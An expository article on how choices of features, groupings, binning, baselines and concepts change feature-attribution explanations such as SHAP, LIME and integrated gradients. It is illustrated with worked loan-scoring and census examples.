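# How the choice of features, baselines and concepts changes what a model explanation shows

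## What an explanation reports and where choices enter

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a short account of why the model produced a given output. People ask for one because the model is usually too large to read. A credit-scoring system may combine thousands of small decision rules, and a language model runs its input through billions of learned numbers. Any readable explanation leaves out nearly all of this detail. Someone has to decide which parts of the input or the model get a score, what to compare them with, and how many of the results to show. Different decisions can produce different explanations of the same model.

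Such explanations can reveal faults that a model's accuracy does not. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) looked at a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

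Suppose a model scores loan applications. Its inputs are the applicant's income, debt, age and several address fields (street, town, postcode, region), and its output is a number between 0 and 1, where higher means a better prospect. An auditor wants to know whether the model relies on age. The auditor has to decide what "relies on" means before running any software to find out.

### Scores for the inputs

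A feature is one unit of a model's input that an explanation scores, such as an applicant's age, a pixel or a word. The score, called an attribution, is a number for how much the feature contributed to one output of the model, so an attribution for age applies to one applicant. In most methods, the attributions for all the features add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Some methods replace the single baseline with background data, a set of real inputs whose values fill in for the absent features.

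The best-known rule for dividing up that total comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for splitting a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Adding feature i then changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). How big the change is depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. For a set N of d features:

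φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose the loan model has only two features, income and age. It outputs 0.40 with both absent, 0.50 with income alone, 0.45 with age alone and 0.75 with both. If income goes in first, it adds 0.10 and age then adds 0.25. If age goes in first, it adds 0.05 and income then adds 0.30. The averages are 0.20 for income and 0.15 for age, which sum to 0.35, the difference between 0.40 and 0.75. Age by itself accounts for only 0.05 of its 0.15, and the other 0.10 is half of an effect that appears only when both features are present. The auditor has to decide whether half of a shared effect counts as "relying on age".

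The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so calculating Shapley values exactly is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the software commonly used to estimate them.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies the same four fairness conditions, and users of SHAP often cite this in its favor. But the proof takes v as given, and v depends on what "absent" means. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model recommends every man and no woman, and in the made-up population all the good lifters are men. One way to handle an absent feature is to fill in values typical of people who share the features that are present. For a man who lifts well, this gives an attribution of 0.05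 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, which the model ignores. If the fill-in values come from the whole population instead, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets zero. Both pairs are exact Shapley values. Our auditor could run into the same problem if older applicants tend to have less debt, because age can then receive a score in a model that ignores it.

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues make the copies by removing parts of the input at random, and they give more weight to copies closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The user sets K, the maximum number of features in the explanation. The parts that LIME removes can differ from the model's own inputs. In a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels, which the software greys out. Another widely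 used method, integrated gradients, adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input.

A reader may learn nothing about other cases from a correct attribution. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) start from all the models a person considers possible. They keep the ones that make the observed prediction, then narrow these to the ones that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the number of ways in which the remaining models could classify a random sample of inputs. By this definition, even exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited complexity, though they become informative when the depth of the trees is limited enough. So an auditor who has one applicant's attributions but doesn't know how complex the model is cannot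 soundly infer from them how it treats anyone else.

### Scores for concepts and internal parts

Attributions relate a model's inputs to its output. Other explanations use the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer between input and output.

Raw activations mean little to a reader, so researchers look in them for concepts. A concept here is a property people can name, such as "striped" or "untrue", that an explanation uses in place of raw features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the word more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, and point out that a network may use units that people have no name for. An explanation built from nameable concepts will miss those units. To find a nameable concept, a researcher collects examples with and without it, records the activations for both groups, and fits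 a direction, called a concept vector, that separates them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The probe dataset is the set of labelled examples used to make a probe, a concept vector or a label for a single neuron. Probes are commonly scored by AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means it ranks them the wrong way round. Barez and colleagues stress that a high score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because activations can carry leftovers that no later layer touches. If the loan model were a neural network, a probe might accurately recover age from its activations even though age had no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, a researcher can erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the output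 changes. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the information goes unused, since another part of the network may hold a copy.

Single neurons are awkward units for an explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder E turns the activations h into a longer list z = E(h), its decoder D rebuilds h from z, and training minimizes the average of

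‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most entries of z to zero. The researcher picks λ to balance the two terms. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Most papers on language models call it a "feature", which is easy to confuse with the features of the input. Training doesn't label the latents, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short label for it.

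A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts and connections that someone offers as the explanation of one behavior. The parts may be layers and neurons, or they may be latents. To find a circuit of latents, researchers often start with an attribution graph, which links the latents active on one prompt by their estimated direct effects on one another. They then select part of the graph as the circuit. This circuit may include only part of the mechanism.

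### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers keep confusing the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with persuasive reasons the model did not use. Such an explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one, because the judge will act on it.

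They therefore argue that nobody can check faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, or by measuring whether users make better decisions with it. They imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this software because the highlighted punctuation would warn them about wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

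Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they might delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. A known weakness of this test is that text with missing words is unlike what the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the words mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, since every explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

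### A different question or an unstable answer

Two explanations of the same prediction may differ because the people who made them asked different questions, in which case both can be right. They may also differ because the method is unstable, and then the difference means nothing.

Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, to illustrate how explanations can answer different questions. At the point where both inputs equal 1, integrated gradients gives different results for different baselines, and both are correct. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, since only that feature differs from the baseline.

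The same thing happens with real loans. Merrick and Taly trained a model on Lending Club data to predict default and looked at a high-income borrower whom the model rejected with a score of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were each 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with applicants the model accepted, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The shift is small, but the 95% confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so chance does not account for it. Changing the comparison group changes the question the explanation addresses. For a rejected applicant, the useful comparison is probably the one with accepted applicants, which explains why the applicant got this score when those people got in.

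An explanation can be unstable when the method samples at random. Merrick and Taly also explained one prediction of a bicycle-rental model using 100 randomly drawn reference inputs. The hour of the day got an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. Anyone who saw only the −10 would conclude that the hour had lowered the forecast. With the full test set as background data, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. LIME also draws its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by closeness made the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A simple precaution is to measure the noise floor, which is how much an explanation changes when only the random seed changes. A difference between two explanations that is no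 larger than this needs no further interpretation.

Different questions may not explain every disagreement between methods. *GRANITE* (2026) starts from two main sources of disagreement, how methods treat interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. Both appeared above, in the income-and-age calculation and in the hiring model. Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that when methods have different settings, their disagreement reflects those settings and not the model. They recommend that researchers first match the output, the features, the baseline and the meaning of a feature's absence, then measure the approximation error, and only then report a real disagreement.

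*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, agrees only in part. It argues that if methods measure different things, anyone who calls an explanation "stable" must name the method, just as a statistician who calls a result significant must name the test. It also reports that, across methods, stability varied by 1.3% for one image classifier, DenseNet201, and dropped by 17.3% for another, InceptionV3. Matching the settings is still the right place to start, but these figures suggest that the amount of disagreement may also depend on the model.

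### Where the choices enter

The auditor of the loan model faces the choices in roughly this order. The first is whether street, town, postcode and region count as four features or as one address. The next is the baseline, which might be an average applicant, a set of accepted applicants or a row of zeros. If the explanation is to use concepts, such as "financially stable", someone has to pick the concepts and then the examples that define them. If the model is a neural network and the auditor looks inside it, someone has to choose the layer, the latents to inspect and how much of a circuit to keep. Finally, the auditor decides how many scores to report, whether to keep their plus and minus signs, and whether to average them over applicants. One complete set of these choices (features, baseline, method, data and display rule) is a specification, and each specification yields one explanation.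 An auditor can easily try several specifications and publish one explanation, and people tend to favor the result they expected.

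## Deciding what counts as one feature and how many to show

The loan auditor first chooses whether to score the address as one feature or several. This choice can also change the score for income, because Shapley values divide a fixed total among however many features there are.

### Splitting and merging features

Suppose a lender adds 12 points to an applicant's score only if income, town and postcode all pass a check, and the baseline is an applicant who fails all three. Whichever feature is added last gets all 12 points, because the score doesn't change until all three pass. Each feature is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4. If an auditor merges town and postcode into one address feature, income and address are each last in half of the orders, so each gets 6. Merging the features raises income's value from 4 to 6 and lowers the combined value of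 town and postcode from 8 to 6, even though the applicant and the scoring rule are the same.

Both results are correct. The first divides the points equally among the three checks, and the second divides them equally between income and address. The gap between the results grows with the number of address fields. If street and region had to pass as well and the auditor scored all four address fields separately, income would get 2.4 points and the address 9.6.

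*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the same effect in a different setting, where Shapley values measure how much each group of training data is worth. Splitting a group into smaller ones raises the total value of the same data, a trick called a "shell company attack". In an explanation, splitting a group of features can also lower its total. Suppose the 12 points come when income passes or when town and postcode both pass. Income then gets 8 points and the two address fields get 2 each, for a total of 4. If the address fields are merged, they get 6 and income gets 6.

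So an auditor who wants a score for the whole address can't simply add up the scores of its fields. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the sum equals the merged score if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. Real models rarely meet both conditions. In simulations with ten features, the two scores differed more as the features became more correlated. They recommend scoring the groups directly, which also takes far less computation. Sorting 50 features into 5 groups reduces it by a factor of more than 10 trillion. They suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another, but say there is no gold standard and that it may be worth explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

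Even the way a lender records the same facts can change an explanation. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a toy credit model that uses income and two counts of late payments. The lender can store the counts as "under three months late" and "over three months late", or as "all late payments" and "over three months late". Both pairs hold the same information, and they rewrite the model's formula so that its output stays the same. Their applicant has 40 payments over three months late and none under. Any one nonzero input is enough to push the model's output from about 0 to about 1. With the first pair, the count of shorter delays is zero and gets no attribution, so income and late payments each get about 1/2. With the second pair, both counts are 40, and together they get about 2/3.

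Integrated gradients gives the same total for both pairs, but its total can change when a feature is stored as a ratio. In a bankruptcy example, Chen and colleagues store a company's retained earnings first as an amount and then as a share of its total assets. The combined credit for assets and earnings drops from 0.58 to 0.49 with integrated gradients, and from 0.66 to 0.50 with Shapley values.

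Both discrepancies disappear if the auditor groups the related features first and calculates Shapley values for the groups. An auditor who wants a score for each field can use the Owen value, which divides the credit among the groups and then among the members of each group. In the 12-point example, this gives income 6 and the two address fields 3 each. Chen and colleagues also tried the Owen value on a public credit dataset, with a borrower whose 30-day late payment had become a 60-day one. The summed Shapley values for late payments went down although the borrower's record had got worse, a fault the Owen values did not have.

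Categories cause the same difficulty, because software often stores them as several columns. With one-hot encoding, an occupation field with 15 possible values becomes 15 yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". If SHAP runs on these columns, occupation gets 15 attributions, and their sum does not in general equal the attribution occupation would get as one feature. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, simulated a model with one three-valued category and three numeric features, and the summed attribution often had the wrong sign. They propose treating all the columns of a category as one feature. A practical way to do this, given in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), is to wrap the encoding step and the model into one function and run SHAP on the original inputs.

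Text offers even more choices. Sarpong and Commey list tokens (words or pieces of words), spans, sentences and whole documents as possible units for a language model, and they want researchers to choose one in advance.

### What a short list leaves out

Suppose the auditor scores 13 features for one applicant. Income gets 0.30, debt 0.20, age 0.15, and ten address fields get 0.04 each. A list of the top three features shows income, debt and age. The address fields add up to 0.40, more than income, but none of them appears. Anyone who saw only the list would conclude that where the applicant lives had little effect on the model's output.

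Related features are especially likely to drop off a list in this way. Jullum and colleagues point out that when features depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution is spread over all of them as many small values.

Software and law both encourage short lists. The waterfall plot in SHAP shows at most ten rows by default and combines the smallest features in the bottom row. With the 13 features here, that row would combine four address fields worth 0.16, while the other six address fields would have their own rows. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. It doesn't set a number, but according to its official commentary, *Interp 9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Notices about credit scores are legally limited to four key factors, or five in one case (Federal Register,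 2011).

Four reasons may well be enough for an applicant, but if the lender ranks single fields, the notice could omit the address even when it influenced the refusal most, because its influence is split across several fields. Grouping related features before ranking them avoids this. Showing how many features the list omits, and their total influence, also helps. That total should ignore signs, since five fields at +0.04 and five at −0.04 would otherwise sum to zero.

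### Binning ages and merging categories

Data engineers often sort ages into ranges, or bins, before a model uses them. They also merge small categories, for example by grouping several races as "other". In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how these steps affect SHAP. They used XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, on two datasets from a 2018 US census survey of Virginia. In the first, with 46,144 people and 8 features, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, it predicts whether a person has public health insurance.

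For the income data, age was sorted into 5 or 10 bins, which either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. Age's rank among the features moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Using more bins generally made age more important.

Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each of these codings, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model that receives only five age bins cannot use age to distinguish two people in the same bin, so a lower score for age may accurately reflect how that model uses it.

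They also give an example in which the model stays fixed. For one person in the income data, age ranked first with an attribution of 0.99. They then sorted age into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median age in the bin. The attribution fell to 0.37, and age ranked fifth. They say this happens because binning can make an unusual value look ordinary. In the insurance data, for example, one person's age of 22 stood out as low only before binning, and afterward its attribution was negligible.

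Hwang and colleagues began with four categories for race: White, Black, Asian and Other. In the income data, reducing these to any one category versus the rest lowered the average SHAP value of race. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that merging weakens it. The merged feature can't distinguish the two groups, so its low score doesn't mean they are treated equally. The auditor therefore needs to know how the lender coded race and age, especially since a lender could choose a coding to hide something.

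The income data has only 8 features, so the shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking includes the one-hot columns. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on what counted as one feature. For race, Hwang and colleagues added the columns' attributions together, but by Amoukou and colleagues' argument, this sum may not equal the score of race as a single feature.

### SHAP and LIME on the same binned ages

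Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, avoided both complications. Patel trained one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then froze it. The forest takes 12 features and converts them internally into 106 columns, but Patel kept each categorical feature whole. Before each age reached the forest, Patel replaced it with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, giving six conditions. In every condition, Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the forest's predictions for the same 120 people, with three random seeds for SHAP and five for LIME.

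Patel also reran each method on the original ages with different seeds to measure its noise floor for age. The table shows the median change in age's attribution as a multiple of this floor, so a value above 1 means binning changed the attribution more than rerunning the method did.

| Bins for age | SHAP: change ÷ noise floor | LIME: change ÷ noise floor | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
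| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions and LIME in only two, both with three bins. Without the noise floor, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of binning. Binning may still have affected LIME where the ratio was below 1. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, which removes most of the random variation from that comparison, while the noise floor compares different seeds. But in those conditions, a person who ran LIME once on each version could not tell the effect from chance.

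The forest's accuracy barely reflected these effects. Its AUROC was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.909 with binned ones. But depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. A change counted as unusually large if it was larger than 95% of the changes that came from rerunning SHAP.

Binning barely changed the order of the features. Patel compared the rankings before and after binning with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. The median was never below 0.979 for either method, and in every condition the median person had the same top three features as before. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data changed its ranking more, with a median correlation of 0.944. A reader who only wants to know the top three features would probably not notice the binning, but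 it would matter to someone who wants to know how much age counted, since in the coarsest condition age's share of the total attribution typically changed by about five percentage points under SHAP.

### Binning also changes the input

Freezing the model does not keep everything else the same. To score a feature, SHAP builds test records that mix the applicant x with a person b from the background data. Each record has x's values for the features in a set S and b's values for the others. Write q for the step that replaces an age with its bin's midpoint. Since q changes only age, binning the mixed record gives the same result as binning both people first and then mixing them:

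q(mix(x, b, S)) = mix(q(x), q(b), S)

This holds for every record that SHAP builds. If f is the frozen model, f∘q is the model with the binning step in front, and B is the background data, then

SHAP(f∘q, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The left side is the explanation Patel computed. The right side is an ordinary explanation of the original model, but for a person of a different age and with different ages in the background data. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 gets an age of 29.2, so a 38-year-old's explanation is really for someone aged 29.2. Patel checked the identity on 12 people in two conditions and found that the two sides were exactly equal.

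Part of the change in SHAP's attributions may therefore be a correct response to a different age, and Patel argues that no experiment with a frozen model can separate this part from the part that is SHAP's fault. The same applies to Hwang and colleagues' example, where age fell from first to fifth in one person's ranking of features and the model received a median age instead of the real one.

The identity does not hold for LIME, which draws its altered copies using the original ages. After binning, the model's output changes in steps as age rises, and LIME fits a straight line through the steps, which may be why it reacts less than SHAP. Patel offers two other possible reasons. First, SHAP's attributions must add up to the model's output minus its average output, so any change in the output must show up in some feature's score, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear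 model. Second, LIME's random variation may hide an effect of similar size. Patel couldn't tell which of these reasons is right, and a method can be stable without being informative, so the results are not a reason to think LIME more trustworthy.

LIME users may also be binning their data without knowing it. By default, the software sorts every numeric feature into four bins before it fits the linear model. Patel switched this off because otherwise LIME would have binned the "original" ages too.

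### Why the two studies disagree about rankings

Hwang and colleagues report shifts of up to 20 places, while Patel finds rankings almost unchanged. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what they counted. Hwang and colleagues' figure is the largest shift for any person, in a ranking that includes one-hot columns. Patel's figures are medians for 12 whole features, and a median can stay high while a minority of people see large changes.

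A correlation over the whole ranking is also a poor measure of how far a single feature moves. With 12 features, if age moves two places and its neighbors shift to make room, the Spearman correlation is 0.979, the same as Patel's lowest median. Even if age fell from first place to fifth, the correlation would be 0.93, which most people would call stable. Under SHAP in the coarsest condition, age moved at least one place for 80% of people. Still, the top three features stayed the same for the typical person, so a fall from first to fifth can't have been common in Patel's data.

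Retraining may explain some of the difference. When Patel trained a second forest on ages grouped into five equally filled bins, the typical change in SHAP's score for age was about twice as large as with the frozen forest. But retraining can't explain all of the difference, because the fall from first to fifth in Hwang and colleagues' study happened with a fixed model. The studies also used different datasets and kinds of model, and neither study varied these one at a time. Patel's result covers one feature, one dataset and one model, which is too little to show that binning generally leaves rankings unchanged. An auditor who cares about age should report how far age itself moved.

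### Dropping features with a low average score

Data scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many people and drop the features that average near zero. How they split the features affects which ones they drop. With a cutoff of 0.05, they would drop ten address fields that average 0.04 each, although together those fields might matter more than income.

A low average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feature shifts the score by 0.5 for one applicant in a hundred and does nothing for the rest, its average is 0.005.

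Discarding a feature can be unsafe even when its average is exactly zero, which means its SHAP value is zero for everyone in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet the first has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP mixes values from different data points, and many of the mixtures fall off the ring, where the model can take whatever values make the contributions cancel. The example proves that the usual practice has no guarantee, but because the researchers had to search for such a model with an optimization program, it doesn't show how often the practice fails on ordinary models.

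Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before running SHAP. A row might then combine one person's income with another's age and a third's town. Each feature keeps its range of values, but the links between features disappear. The analyst calculates SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled table as the background data too, then averages the absolute values. The SHAP software needs no changes.

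The guarantee is easiest to state for exact values. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of the features' values, including combinations that never occur together in the real data, then the model's output does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. The real data is part of this larger set, so dropping the feature is safe. For averages that are small but not zero, suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the average absolute SHAP value of one feature over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function g that doesn't use the feature satisfies

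average of (f − g)² < d²ε

where the average is again over the shuffled distribution. With a finite table and SHAP's usual approximation, ε becomes ε + η, where η is a sampling error that is usually small.

The factor d² makes this a weak guarantee. With 12 features and an average of 0.01, which most analysts would call negligible, the bound is 144 × 0.01 = 1.44. This bound is uninformative because the squared difference between two outputs from 0 to 1 can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, would require an average below about 0.00007. The bound also covers the shuffled data as a whole, so the error for the real applicants could be larger if they make up only a small part of it.

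Shuffling can also give a feature too high a score. The model may react to the feature only in combinations that no real applicant has, and the analyst would then keep a feature that makes no difference to anyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already select features with SHAP and want some guarantee that a feature with a very low score is safe to drop. They do not recommend it as a first choice for selecting features, because better methods exist.

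## Choosing the baseline for an attribution

After the auditor chooses the features, each one needs a baseline, a value that stands for its absence. A loan model can't run with the income field blank, so the explanation software must fill in a number. Depending on that number, the same applicant's income can get a positive, negative or zero score.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses a single baseline, which makes the effect of the choice easy to follow. Write x for the actual input, x′ for the baseline and f for the model. The attribution for feature i is

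IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the model's output changes as feature i increases and the other features stay fixed. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

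The sensitivity at the input alone is often misleading. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that a model's output can level off even when it depends heavily on a feature. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For someone who earns $80,000, the sensitivity to income is zero, because a small raise would not change the score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero income attributes 0.5 to income, which is the full increase in the score between $0 and $50,000.

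The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). To see why, let g(α) be the model's output a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The integral of this slope from α = 0 to α = 1 is the sum of the attributions, and it also equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

Take the model f = x₁ × x₂ again, this time with the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

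| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution for x₁ | Attribution for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the baseline (1, 0), for example, x₁ moves from 1 to 2 while x₂ moves from 0 to 3. The sensitivity to x₁ equals the current value of x₂, which averages 1.5 along the way. Since x₁ moves a distance of 1, its attribution is 1.5. The sensitivity to x₂ also averages 1.5, but x₂ moves a distance of 3, so its attribution is 4.5. The attributions sum to 6 for all three baselines because the model outputs 0 at each one. Exact Shapley values match these attributions when computed with the same baselines, so the effect is not specific to integrated gradients.

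In the last row, x₁ gets zero attribution, although the output would fall to 0 if x₁ did. This is because x₁ equals its baseline value, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, and so is the attribution, whatever the model does. The same happens to black pixels when the baseline is a black image. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale in which integrated gradients leaves the black parts of the animal unmarked. A white baseline would have the same effect on white pixels.

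Software approximates the integral by adding up the sensitivity at points along the line, 500 in Sturmfels and colleagues' article. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the user needs more points. This check can't reveal a badly chosen baseline, because the attributions should add up for any baseline. It can't justify the straight line either, because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the total depends only on the endpoints, while the split between features depends on the path. In the first row of the table, moving x₁ all the way before x₂ would attribute all 6 points to x₂, and the opposite order would attribute them all to x₁.

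### Zero, average and blurred baselines

Many programs use a baseline of zero for every feature by default. The attributions then explain why the output differs from the output for an input of all zeros. That comparison makes sense only if zero means the feature is absent. For a loan applicant, a row of zeros describes someone aged 0 with no income. If the software stores occupation as a code from 0 to 3, 0 is one of the occupations. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, none of the patient's high risk is attributed to blood sugar.

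A common alternative is to use the average of each feature as the baseline, so that the attribution explains why a case differs from a typical one. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data in which one feature had an average of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. If the network has learned this perfectly, a case with the value 1 gets an attribution of +1 for that feature with a baseline of zero and −1 with the average as the baseline. Both are correct, because the feature added 1 to the outcome, which is 1 less than it adds on average.

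Data scientists often rescale features so that each has an average of zero, which makes a zero baseline the same as an average baseline. An auditor who reads that an explanation used zeros therefore needs to know how the lender scaled the data. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, where they knew the true effect of every feature, methods with a zero baseline captured non-linear effects less well when zero was not the average. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed this for the methods that let the user choose a baseline.

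They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods. Their evidence supports this for simple data, but their simulated features had no interactions or correlations, the two main sources of disagreement in *GRANITE*. Their measure of agreement also ignored constant shifts in the attributions, which are what a change of baseline produces in a simple additive model.

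If the baseline is the average applicant, someone with an average income gets an attribution of zero for income, even if income matters more to the model than any other feature. An average may also not resemble any real input. If half of the applicants own a home, the average is halfway between owning and not owning one, and the average of a large collection of photographs is close to a plain grey rectangle.

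A plain image that looks empty to people may not be neutral for a model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave image classifiers only the baseline as input, and for most baselines the classifier still confidently predicted a class. Anyone can run this check before using a baseline. If the loan model gives the average applicant a score of 0.8, the attributions explain how far another applicant's score is from 0.8, and the reader should know that.

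For photographs, another option is a blurred copy of the image. The blurred copy keeps the rough colors and shapes, so the attribution shows which details made the difference. Pixels that resemble their neighbors, such as those in a plain blue sky, hardly change under blurring, so they get little credit even if the classifier relies on them. Blurring makes even less sense for a table, where the columns have no natural neighbors. To include a blurred baseline for tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results.

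Sturmfels and colleagues also considered two baselines meant to avoid the blind spot. One consists of random noise, but a noisy pixel can match the real one by chance and so hide it. The other sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so that none can match. However, this baseline contains much information about the original image, so it hardly represents absence.

Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets, including credit card fraud and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. No baseline was best everywhere, but constant, blurred and average baselines generally did well, as did copies of the input with some noise added. Uniform random and maximum-distance baselines often did little better than a random control.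 Haug and colleagues suspect that these two produce records unlike any in the data, such as outliers. The constant baseline may have done well partly because they had rescaled the numeric features to an average of zero, which makes a row of zeros close to an average record.

Uniform noise was among the better baselines in Sturmfels and colleagues' tests on photographs, but a baseline that works for images may be a poor choice for a loan model.

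### Real cases as the baseline

An auditor can use a set of real inputs, called background data, instead of one artificial baseline. The software calculates the attributions with each real input as the baseline, then averages them. This is called expected gradients when applied to integrated gradients, and SHAP does something similar. The averaged attributions describe how this case differs from the cases the model usually receives.

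Averaging attributions over many real baselines can give a different result from using the average of those baselines. Suppose a model's risk score is 0 for normal blood sugar and 1 for levels that are far too low or far too high. Half of the background patients have levels that are far too low and half have levels that are far too high, so their average is normal. For a patient with a normal level, the average baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of 0. Each real patient used as a baseline gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the average attribution is −1. The −1 is more useful, since normal blood sugar is the reason this patient's risk is lower than the background patients'.

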